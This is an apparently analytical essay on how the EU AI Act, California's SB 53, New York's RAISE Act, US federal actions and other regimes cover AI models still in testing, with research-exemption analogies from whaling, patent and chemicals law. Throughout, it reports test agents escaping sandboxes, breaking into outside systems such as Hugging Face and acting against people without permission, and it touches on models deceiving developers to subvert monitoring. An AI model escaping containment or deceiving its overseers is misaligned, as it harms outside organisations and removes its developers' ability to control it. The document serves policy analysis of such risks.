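Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that a case-by-case approach was "not enough for legal certainty". He has a point, since a lab needs to know as soon as an incident happens whether it must report it, rather than after the Commission has studied the case. He thinks the existing Act should be enough but would need updating if the exemption turned out to cover models that break out of their tests. In his view, the risk begins when the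 technology becomes available rather than when the public gets access.

Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, argues that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. That is a reasonable account of what legislators would have wanted, but a court would still need wording in the Act that supports it.

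### Is an escape "testing in real world conditions"?

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts testing before release, but makes an exception for "testing in real world conditions". That exception is the one most likely to apply when a model under test harms outsiders. Article 3(57) defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside the laboratory, "with a view to" gathering data and checking that the system conforms to the Act.

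The Hugging Face incident meets some of these conditions, since it lasted only days and took place outside the laboratory. But OpenAI was measuring hacking ability in a simulation, not testing a system in the setting where customers would use it. It also wasn't seeking data from Hugging Face or evidence of legal conformity. The words "with a view to" refer to the tester's aim, and OpenAI was trying to keep its models contained.

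An accidental escape is therefore probably not testing in real world conditions. This is an odd result, because a company that plans a careful public trial loses the exclusion, while one that loses control of a private test keeps it. A court could avoid this by considering the exception's purpose, which is presumably to protect outsiders once a test can affect them, but it would have to interpret the definition very broadly. Repeated escapes would make that interpretation somewhat easier to justify, because a developer that knows models can escape its sandbox can hardly keep calling it a closed environment.

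The Commission could also argue that the excluded testing ended when the agents left the sandbox, so the break-in was never part of it. But the agents were still working on the tasks in the test. Another argument could rest on the requirement in Article 2(8) that excluded activities comply with applicable EU law. If compliance is a condition of the exclusion, an unlawful intrusion would end it, but the sentence reads more naturally as a reminder that other laws still apply.

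Winning any of these arguments would remove only one of Küsters's obstacles. The Act would then apply to the escaped test, but Article 55 would still place no duty on OpenAI for a model it had never put on the market. To cover the research model, the Commission would still need its theory about internal use or proof of a shared pre-training run.

### What the AI Office can order

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, after the break-ins. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

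Sources disagree about whether the AI Office can also keep a model off the market. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the firm William Fry, told MLex that the office cannot restrict models and that fines are "the height" of its powers. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that the office can restrict them.

Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, and under Article 101 it may fine a provider that does not comply. Scannell is right that the AI Office cannot remove a model itself, but wrong if he means that it has no say over market access. For a company with many European customers, a request backed by a fine of 3% of turnover may work almost as well as a ban. As Scannell also points out, it would achieve much less if people could still get the model online.

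Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model does little when only its developer's staff can access it. Measures that change how a lab runs its tests would help more. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators might limit a model's internet access until the developer has fixed the safety problems. Article 93 lets the Commission request such mitigation, but only after its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk.

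Evaluations require skilled staff, and the AI Office has few. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when the office's enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the office had the legal powers it needed but required more resources, expertise and political backing.

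Requesting information takes less effort. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that companies can be fined for refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell other models in the EU, so neither can claim that it is not a provider at all. They could still refuse to answer questions about a particular model by arguing that Article 2(8) excludes it, but they would risk a fine if they were wrong.

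### Enforcement so far

By early September the Commission had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies, its first step under these powers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the requests on 9 October to the scientific panel that advises on the Act. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the topics included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Questions about containment are hard to separate from testing, so the Commission was already asking about activity that a broad reading of Article 2(8) would exclude.

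Virkkunen said in Dublin on 14 October that the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules", but she did not name any company. The same day, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. Constantin writes that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office had found the documents insufficient.

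The Commission could open formal investigations in December or January, according to a 4 December Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission wanted to know whether the models had hit any organisations based in the EU.

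The same sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This looks like a better legal basis than the duty to report. The Commission repeated to Soares its view that the duty to assess risk lasts for a model's whole life. If so, OpenAI's risk assessment for Sol had to cover the risk of Sol escaping during a test, and the Commission would not have to prove that the escape was a serious incident.

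Timing may be a problem for the Commission. The duties have applied since August 2025, but the break-ins took place before the Commission could impose fines. The companies will presumably object to any penalty for conduct before 2 August. The Commission would have a stronger case over faults that continued after that date, such as an inadequate risk assessment that a company never corrected. In early September, MLex reported another incident involving OpenAI's models, which affected a German website. That case would at least provide the European connection, though its timing would matter too.

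### Data breach, computer misuse and liability law

Other laws cover these incidents whether or not the model was on the market, but most place duties on the victim or require proof of a guilty mind.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a breach of personal data includes accidental access, so access by an AI model also counts. The organisation responsible for the data must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, requires the organisations it covers to send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month.

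After a break-in, these duties fall mainly on the organisation whose systems the intruder entered. HSF Kramer points out that regulators will also examine that organisation's own security. Both deadlines start when the organisation becomes aware of the break-in. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's case had not noticed anything, so their deadlines would not have started until somebody told them. Breach notification law is therefore a weak substitute for a duty on the lab, which holds the records of what its model did.

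Criminal law applies to the attacker, but it requires a guilty mind. Under section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person must intend to gain access to a computer and know that the access is unauthorised. OpenAI has said it neither instructed nor foresaw the attack. Section 3 also covers recklessness about damage, and its phrase "causing an act to be done" could include setting an agent to work. But HSF Kramer doubts that section 3 applies when the human did not know the agent was acting against an outside system. A developer that ignored several warnings would be in a weaker position. No court has yet decided how these offences apply to the operator of an autonomous agent.

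Civil liability fits the facts better because a victim can win a negligence claim without proving intent. The victim has to prove only that the company owed the victim a duty of care, breached that duty and caused the loss. A court could consider who approved the test, which safeguards the company had turned off and how it responded to earlier alerts. HSF Kramer also raises vicarious liability, under which an employer is liable for an employee's wrongdoing even if the employer did not know about it, but it is untested whether this extends to an AI agent.

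Product liability is less promising. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that under the EU's Product Liability Directive a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. He asked whether an AI company should only have to say that it did not want the escape, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent one. The revised directive covers only products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so it will not apply to the cases from that summer.

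### California's case against OpenAI

California has taken the most forceful action so far. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court under two general laws that apply whether or not a model is on sale. The state's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law protects rights that a community shares.

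The California Attorney General argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges deception, because OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control but, he contends, broke its own internal policies. A lab that had promised less would be less exposed to the deception claim, but the nuisance claim would apply even to a lab that had promised nothing, because it depends on the danger to outsiders.

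The investigation's legal power to demand information has produced a count of incidents that OpenAI had not disclosed voluntarily, but not a full account of them. According to Xinhua, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, while it had publicly disclosed 27 incidents. Bonta served a subpoena on 30 September and complains that OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

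Bonta is asking for up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by both defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. Counting each misleading statement, or each customer who relied on one, could produce a much larger sum. He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices. His most important request is probably an order to end the nuisance, because a judge could use it to set conditions on OpenAI's future tests.

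The court has not ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit singles out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI has published and to its stronger safeguards. Similar accidents at other labs are a weak defence to a claim that OpenAI ran its own tests carelessly. But they do show a limit of the lawsuit, since an order against OpenAI would not bind Anthropic or Google.

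## Which laws outside the EU cover models before release?

California's lawsuit relies on general laws, but the state also has a statute for frontier developers, and New York has passed a similar one. Both statutes cover unreleased models. The federal government has no such statute, but in June 2026 it used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and it now reviews new models under secret terms.

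### California's SB 53

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), most duties depend on who the developer is, and rarely on whether a model has been released. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model with the intention of exceeding the law's computing threshold. The heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

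To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, so internal use is not deployment. Giving outsiders access mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate the model is not deployment either. A lab can therefore give a model to a testing agency without taking on the duties of a release. The AI Act leaves open whether such access counts as a release.

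The only major duty that depends on deployment is publishing a transparency report, so a developer need not publish one for a model it keeps in-house. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators took part.

The other duties begin earlier. A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and must follow it. The framework has to describe:

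- how the company protects the weights of unreleased models from theft and tampering
- how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally"
- how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The California Legislature did not define "extensively", and it let companies decide what their protocols contain. A company with weak protocols complies as long as it describes and follows them.

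A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The risk can come from developing, storing or using a model as well as from deploying it.

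Under California's SB 53, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The developer can choose another reasonable schedule by telling the office in writing, without the office's approval. The developer writes the summary itself, and the law gives the office no right to see the underlying assessment.

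The office must restrict these internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the state's public records law does not apply to them. The office may share incident reports and whistleblower reports with the governor, legislators, the federal government and other state agencies, but the law does not list the summaries among the documents it may share. So the Attorney General, the only official who can sue over a breach, may not routinely see the documents that would reveal one.

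The duty to report incidents probably did not cover the Hugging Face break-in. Nobody reported a death or injury, and nothing suggests damage close to $1 billion. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking rather than deception, so the exclusion might not help the company, but California would still have to prove both the deception and the increased risk. This may be one reason the state sued OpenAI under consumer and nuisance law instead.

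Under SB 53, large developers face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty applies to missing documents, unreported incidents, misleading statements about risk and failure to follow the company's own framework. A $1 million penalty would be 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to it. The law does not authorise anyone to inspect a model or order a company to stop using one.

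With no inspectors, employees are probably the best check on a misleading summary. A developer may not retaliate against staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents for reporting a violation or a substantial danger from catastrophic risk to the Attorney General or a federal authority. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who raises a concern. These rules also apply to unreleased models. Other engineers have only the weaker protection of California's general whistleblower law, although they may use an internal model far more than the safety team does.

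### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. She had objected that the original bill was not specific enough, and the amendments bring it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so companies had no duties under it as of December 2026.

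The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats most of California's definitions, including those of deployment, catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. It therefore defines incidents just as narrowly. The main difference is that New York gives its regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, more control.

A large developer must send this office a summary of its internal-use assessments every three months, unless the office agrees to another schedule. The office can share the summaries with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General. A company must report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has happened, so it cannot wait to finish its own investigation. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for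 each later one.

New York also requires large developers to register. They may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model even partly in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid their share of the office's costs. This is the closest either state comes to requiring permission to build a model. But the statement covers only names, addresses, major owners and contact details, and the Act does not let the office reject a statement on the grounds that a model is dangerous. A company that fails to file pays $1,000 a day on top of any other penalty.

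New York's research exemption is much narrower than the AI Act's. It covers accredited New York colleges and universities doing academic research, and Empire AI, a research computing consortium in the state, so a company cannot qualify by calling its work scientific.

The Act applies to models that are developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. A lab that trains a model in Texas and lets engineers in Manhattan use it would probably be operating it in New York. The Dublin office in the earlier example raises the same kind of question under EU law, but the lab with engineers in Manhattan could not argue that it was exempt because its model had never reached a market.

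The office can also write further rules, including requirements to report more after an incident. These powers concern reporting and publication and do not clearly extend to inspecting a model. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the department's rulemaking and enforcement authority broad, and it is broad compared with California's.

### Federal challenges to state laws

No federal statute or court ruling appears to have displaced either law by December 2026. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of a Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, according to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*. The draft has no legal force, but the law firm Pillsbury reports that it would temporarily override some state AI laws if enacted.

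Pillsbury also notes that the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. SB 53 and the RAISE Act instead regulate how developers manage catastrophic risk. A ruling against Colorado would encourage challenges to those two laws but would not decide them.

California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, or where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. New York's law has no clause on contracts, but both states exclude the federal government's lawful activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk.

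California's contract clause removes only the duties that conflict with a lab's federal contract, so a lab with one military customer still has to report on the rest of its internal use. However, the federal agency and the lab write the contract, and they could agree on secrecy terms that prevent the lab from telling California about a particular model.

### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told officials to set up a voluntary review of the most capable models within 60 days. It works as follows:

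1. Officials develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses it to decide which models are "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

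The 30 days therefore come before release to selected partners, which may be well before the public gets access. But they don't apply to a model that a company plans to keep to itself, and the order places no condition on internal deployment. Developers can ask the government to assess a model still under development, but they don't have to.

The benchmark also measures only cyber capabilities. A model that is mediocre at hacking could be left uncovered even if it were very good at automating AI research or helping someone make a biological weapon.

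The order expressly does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". According to an analysis in Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have imposed one without a supporting statute, and the order does not invoke any. Ten days later, the administration used a statutory scheme that the order had not mentioned.

### The export-control order of 12 June

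On 12 June the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The directive also covered the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's account, quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. An official told Axios that the administration had first tried and failed to persuade the company to pause the releases. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

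The directive regulated internal deployment directly because it covered employees. Neither California nor New York can tell a lab which of its engineers may use a model. The Commerce Department could, but only on grounds of nationality, so American staff could have kept using the models for any purpose, with or without safeguards. Export controls are designed to keep technology away from foreigners, and they do little about a model that escapes from a test or misleads the people supervising it.

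The legal basis is also doubtful. US export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export". According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, a model's outputs do not exist until someone asks for them, so a foreign user has only potential access to them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, has said that potential access is not a release. The department could instead have put the models themselves on its control list, but the category that would have covered model weights came from a Biden-era rule that the bureau rescinded in May 2025.

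Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* describes a related dispute. Many developers argue that a model running on American servers has not left the country, so compliance duties should fall mainly on users, but security officials increasingly regard access itself as a transfer of technology. Anthropic complied with the directive, and no court appears to have ruled on it.

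### Does this amount to licensing?

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 two weeks after the order to Anthropic. It had planned a general release but, at the government's request, began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The same day, according to OpenAI's timeline, agents in its cybersecurity test reached the public internet. The government's review of who could use the model would not necessarily reveal how the company was testing it.

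Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these events amount to licensing. He made the argument for Lawfare in October in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026), which also describes what remains unknown about the government's review. In a fuller version for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he accepts that no single step creates a licensing regime. But he argues that the administration now influences the standards for new models, the choice of early users and the release date, and that after what happened to Anthropic, no company can treat a request as optional.

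The same conclusion came earlier from the political right. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day GPT-5.6 launched, described the executive order as a de facto preapproval regime and said that events had confirmed this. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) similarly found that the government was regulating powerful AI in a way it had indicated it would not.

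Conner is right that the companies have good reason to comply, but "licensing" makes the arrangement sound more orderly than it is. A licensing system normally has an application, published criteria, a decision and a way to appeal. In June the government had something closer to a veto. It had a power of uncertain legality to stop a release, and companies did not want to provoke the government. Anthropic released Fable 5 without approval, and the government acted only afterwards.

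A veto can still protect the public. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and he wants Congress to give the president temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and judicial review. He worries that an administration with no published rules could favour its friends, and he cites the Pentagon's separate dispute with Anthropic as a reason not to trust the current one.

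Security powers can therefore put a frontier model under government control as well as exempt it from civilian law. But governments use these powers to protect security as they define it, which may not include the safety of the company's staff, its customers or the organisations its models might harm.

### The review's secret terms

The White House finalised its voluntary framework in August but had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes how the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued.

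The government replied on 30 October. It had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld all of them in full, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The records include a seven-page document dated 31 July, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

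The government relied on three exemptions for the seven-page framework, covering classified information, information that another statute protects, and privileged material within the government. The third does not easily fit a finished document that outsiders have seen. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the large AI companies had read the rules by early September and that open-source developers had largely been left out.

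There is good reason to classify the benchmark, since attackers might learn from it which capabilities matter most. It is much harder to see why the public cannot know who decides, how long a review takes or what happens if a company declines. Conner lists other open questions, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The question about sharing directly affects the EU, which had to negotiate for its access to Mythos 5.

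### China, South Korea and other countries

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, regulate services offered to the public. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is broader and includes safety duties for models trained with very large amounts of computing power. The table compares their clauses on unreleased models and security with those in the two American states' laws.

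| Law | Models before release | Defence and national security |
|---|---|---|
| China, Interim Measures | Exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China | No exclusion; services must not generate content that endangers national security |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | No general research exclusion, but duties fall on businesses that provide AI or use it in products and services | Excludes AI developed and used only for defence or national security, as specified by presidential decree |
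| California, SB 53 | Covers internal use; transparency report due only on deployment | Gives way to conflicting federal contracts; lawful federal activity is not a catastrophic risk |
| New York, RAISE Act | Covers internal use; large developers must register before developing a model | Lawful federal activity is not a catastrophic risk |

China's exclusion is the clearest of the four. A Chinese lab that uses a new model only in-house has no obligations under the Interim Measures, although the country's cybersecurity and data laws still apply to it. The Measures restrict what public services produce on national security grounds, but they give military systems no special treatment.

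South Korea's law has the same weakness as the AI Act. It requires developers above the computing threshold to assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, but it defines a developer as a business that develops AI and provides it. A company could therefore argue that it has no duties for a model it never provides to anyone. Like the EU's, the law's defence exclusion covers only AI used exclusively for defence purposes, but the Korean government specifies by decree which systems qualify.

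Most other countries have even fewer binding rules. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22% of the relevant provisions in the twenty jurisdictions they studied were legally binding. Outside the EU, none of the twenty required developers to have their models evaluated. The sample leaves out the United States and China, where developers build most frontier models.

### Testing by agreement

Outside testers examine models before release, but mostly because companies let them. In May 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to evaluate their models before release. It already had arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic. *CAISI is becoming the frontier-model checkpoint* (2026) describes this as a checkpoint in practice but not a strict legal requirement for release.

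The British government set up what is now the UK AI Security Institute in 2023 without giving it statutory power to demand access to models. The institute can still learn a great deal from voluntary testing. In July 2026 it published an account of nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which agents acted against real systems and people without permission during capability tests (Schwab et al.). Most of these events would probably have fallen below California's threshold for a critical safety incident, so mandatory reporting might never have revealed them.

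A company can also control what testers publish. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI required its own legal and communications staff to approve the report. Readers could not tell whether this requirement affected what METR wrote.

These agreements fail the first and fourth tests of supervision, because no law requires a company to sign one and no authority can punish it for refusing. They also fail the second, because the company tells outsiders only what it has agreed to tell them. They do better on the third test, inspection, which SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not provide for. But the testers have no right to inspect, and a company can show them one version of a model while its staff use another.

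SB 53 can make part of a voluntary arrangement legally binding. A large developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and it can be fined if it doesn't do what it described. If a lab writes that METR will test every model before extensive internal use, it has to let METR test them. But the lab can drop the promise by rewriting the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

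## How have courts and regulators treated research and pre-release exemptions for other activities?

No court appears to have interpreted the AI Act's research exclusions yet. But judges have decided what counts as research under a whaling treaty and under US patent law, and the EU has long had rules for research on chemicals and genetically modified microbes. In several of these fields, as in AI, organisations have had an incentive to describe their ordinary business as research.

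### Japan's Antarctic whaling

The closest international ruling is the International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014). Article VIII of the 1946 whaling convention lets a government permit its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". Whaling under such a permit is "exempt from the operation of this Convention", which is a scope exclusion like those in the AI Act.

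The exemption became much more useful after the International Whaling Commission, the convention's governing body, cut commercial catch limits to zero from the mid-1980s. In 1987, the first season after the ban took effect for Japan, it began a research programme in the Antarctic that killed more than 6,700 minke whales over 18 years. In 2010 Australia sued Japan over the successor programme, JARPA II, which had started in 2005. JARPA II caught far fewer whales than planned.

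| Species | Planned catch per season | Actual catch |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic minke whale | 850, plus or minus 10% | 853 in the first season, about 450 a year on average, 103 in 2012–13 |
| Fin whale | 50, after two trial seasons with a target of 10 | 18 in the first seven seasons together |
| Humpback whale | 50, after two trial seasons with none | None |

Japan first argued that the Court could ask only whether its decision to issue whaling permits was arbitrary, manifestly unreasonable or made in bad faith. By the end of the hearings, it had accepted a stricter standard, that the decision had to be objectively reasonable. The Court held that the purpose of the whaling "cannot depend simply on that State's perception". It asked whether the programme involved scientific research, and then whether its design and implementation were reasonable for achieving its stated scientific aims. It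 expected Japan to explain the basis for its choices.

The Court declined to define scientific research. Australia had proposed four criteria: clear and achievable objectives, appropriate methods, peer review and no harm to whale stocks. The Court thought these described good science rather than the meaning of the treaty. It accepted that JARPA II was broadly scientific research because the programme collected and analysed data systematically, so the deciding question was whether Japan was killing the whales *for* that research.

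The Court accepted that officials may have several goals at once, so mixed motives did not disqualify the programme. The convention also allows the sale of meat from research whaling. But the scientific aims alone had to justify the number of whales killed, so Japan could not kill more to raise money.

Japan failed this test mainly because it could not explain its catch targets. JARPA II had much the same aims as the earlier programme, yet the minke target had roughly doubled. Japan had calculated the minke target over a six-year period but the targets for the larger whales over twelve years, and a shorter period generally requires more whales. Its reasons for choosing six years changed, and its own expert witness called the period "arbitrary".

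The low catches also counted against Japan. It blamed a fire on its main ship and sabotage by activists, and the Court accepted that sabotage might explain part of the shortfall. But Japan never revised its aims or targets, and it maintained that smaller catches could still produce useful results. This made it harder to see why it needed 850 whales a year. After killing about 3,600 minke whales, it could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, which used data from nine of them. In 2012 the head of its Fisheries Agency had told a parliamentary committee that the programme was needed for "a stable supply of minke whale meat".

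The Court ruled by 12 votes to 4 that the permits fell outside the exemption and ordered Japan to revoke them. It held that the convention's bans covered all whaling outside the research exemption except aboriginal subsistence whaling, so it did not need to decide whether Japan's whaling was commercial. A lab that lost the AI Act's research exclusion would be in a better position than Japan, because it could still argue that it had never placed its model on the market.

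### What Japan did next

Japan called off its next Antarctic hunt but planned a new research programme for the following year, according to the South China Morning Post's *Japan to start new 'research whaling' in Antarctic, despite IWC resolution*. RNZ (2015) reported that the plan was to kill up to 333 minke whales a year for 12 years. DW's *Japan's whaling fleet sails again* (2015) describes this as a two-thirds cut, which is true of the planned catch, but 333 was more than three times the number Japan had actually caught in 2012–13.

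A panel of experts from the whaling commission found that Japan's proposal "does not demonstrate the need for lethal sampling", according to Mongabay's *Expert panel rebukes Japan's new whaling proposal* (2015). Under the convention, governments must submit research permits for scientific review before issuing them, but reviewers such as this panel cannot block a permit. Japan's fleet sailed in December 2015 and killed 333 whales, according to WVTF's *Japanese Fleet Kills 333 Whales in the Antarctic* (2016). The Institute of Cetacean Research, which runs Japan's research whaling, says the programme's main objectives were to prepare for future commercial whaling.

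Australia could not easily sue again. In October 2015 Japan had withdrawn its consent to the Court's jurisdiction over disputes about "living resources of the sea", according to Legal Planet's *Japan Removes Whaling from ICJ Jurisdiction* (2015). *ICJ and Japan*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says Japan did so because the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea has its own procedure for such disputes, which allows scientific experts to take part. The ministry also maintains that Japan abided by the 2014 judgment, which is true in a narrow sense because the order covered only JARPA II.

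In 2019 Japan left the whaling convention and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. AP reported an initial quota of 227 whales for the rest of that year. Japan's Antarctic research now uses only non-lethal methods such as sightings, small tissue samples and satellite tags, according to the Fisheries Agency of Japan's *Japan's continued cooperation with the IWC after its withdrawal from the ICRW*. Japan stopped killing whales for research there once it could hunt commercially at home, which makes its earlier claim that the research required killing them less convincing.

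After the ruling stopped one programme, Japan designed another and then avoided the Court. A company cannot withdraw from the AI Act in the same way, but it can describe its internal work differently or keep a model and its output out of the EU.

### Two American patent cases

US courts have read one research exemption from patent infringement claims very narrowly and another broadly. Neither exempts researchers from safety rules, so the rulings show more about how judges reason about research than about how they would treat a dangerous experiment.

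The narrow reading comes from *Madey v. Duke*, a 2002 decision by the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court that hears patent cases. The physicist John Madey sued Duke University for using free-electron laser equipment covered by his patents. Duke relied on the experimental use defence, which has no basis in statute. According to *Renting Space on the Shoulders of Giants* (Saunders, 2003), judges created the defence nearly 200 years ago and have always construed it narrowly.

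The trial court had accepted Duke's defence, largely because Duke is a non-profit university. The appeals court reversed that part of the decision and limited the defence to experiments done "for amusement, to satisfy idle curiosity, or for strictly philosophical inquiry". Work that furthers an institution's "legitimate business" does not qualify, even if it has no commercial application. Duke's business is education and research, and its projects also bring in students, staff and grants. The court added that Duke had to prove the defence, and it sent the case back for reconsideration. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in 2003.

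Two years later, the Supreme Court interpreted a different exemption much more generously. In *Merck KGaA v. Integra Lifesciences I, Ltd*, Scalia (2005) wrote for a unanimous court about a statute that protects the use of patented inventions "solely for uses reasonably related" to preparing information for a drug regulator. The Federal Circuit had limited the exemption to clinical research that contributed "relatively directly" to information the Food and Drug Administration considers. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court rejected that limit and held that the exemption also covers preclinical studies.

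Much of the difference comes from the wording. The judges in *Madey* applied a defence that earlier judges had created and kept narrow, while the judges in *Merck* applied a phrase chosen by Congress. "Reasonably related" is a loose test, even with the word "solely" in front of it.

The purpose of the statute also favoured Merck. Congress wrote the exemption so that makers of generic drugs could test them before a patent expired. Otherwise, as Dorsey & Whitney's *Merck v. Integra Safe Harbor in Uncharted Waters* (2005) explains, the patent holder would in effect keep its monopoly while competitors did the testing the regulator required. But the court did not limit the exemption to generics. Drug research often fails, and Scalia wrote, in a passage quoted by BioWorld, that the exemption leaves "adequate space for experimentation and failure on the road to regulatory approval".

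The exempt work in *Merck* was meant to produce results that a regulator would examine before anyone could sell the drug. An AI lab that relies on Article 2(8) may also be preparing a product for release, but the AI Act does not require it to get approval for a general-purpose model. A court therefore has less reason to assume that someone else will check the work later.

### The one-tonne limit for chemicals

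REACH, the EU's 2006 regulation on chemicals, distinguishes scientific from product-oriented research. Scientific research means experiments, analysis or chemical research carried out "under controlled conditions" with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research covers work to develop a product or further develop a substance, including in a pilot plant or in full-scale production.

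Under European Chemicals Agency guidance, conditions are controlled if a laboratory has procedures to minimise or control the exposure of people and the environment. For example, it might let only qualified staff handle the substance and collect the waste. The one-tonne limit matches the point at which manufacturers and importers generally have to register a substance.

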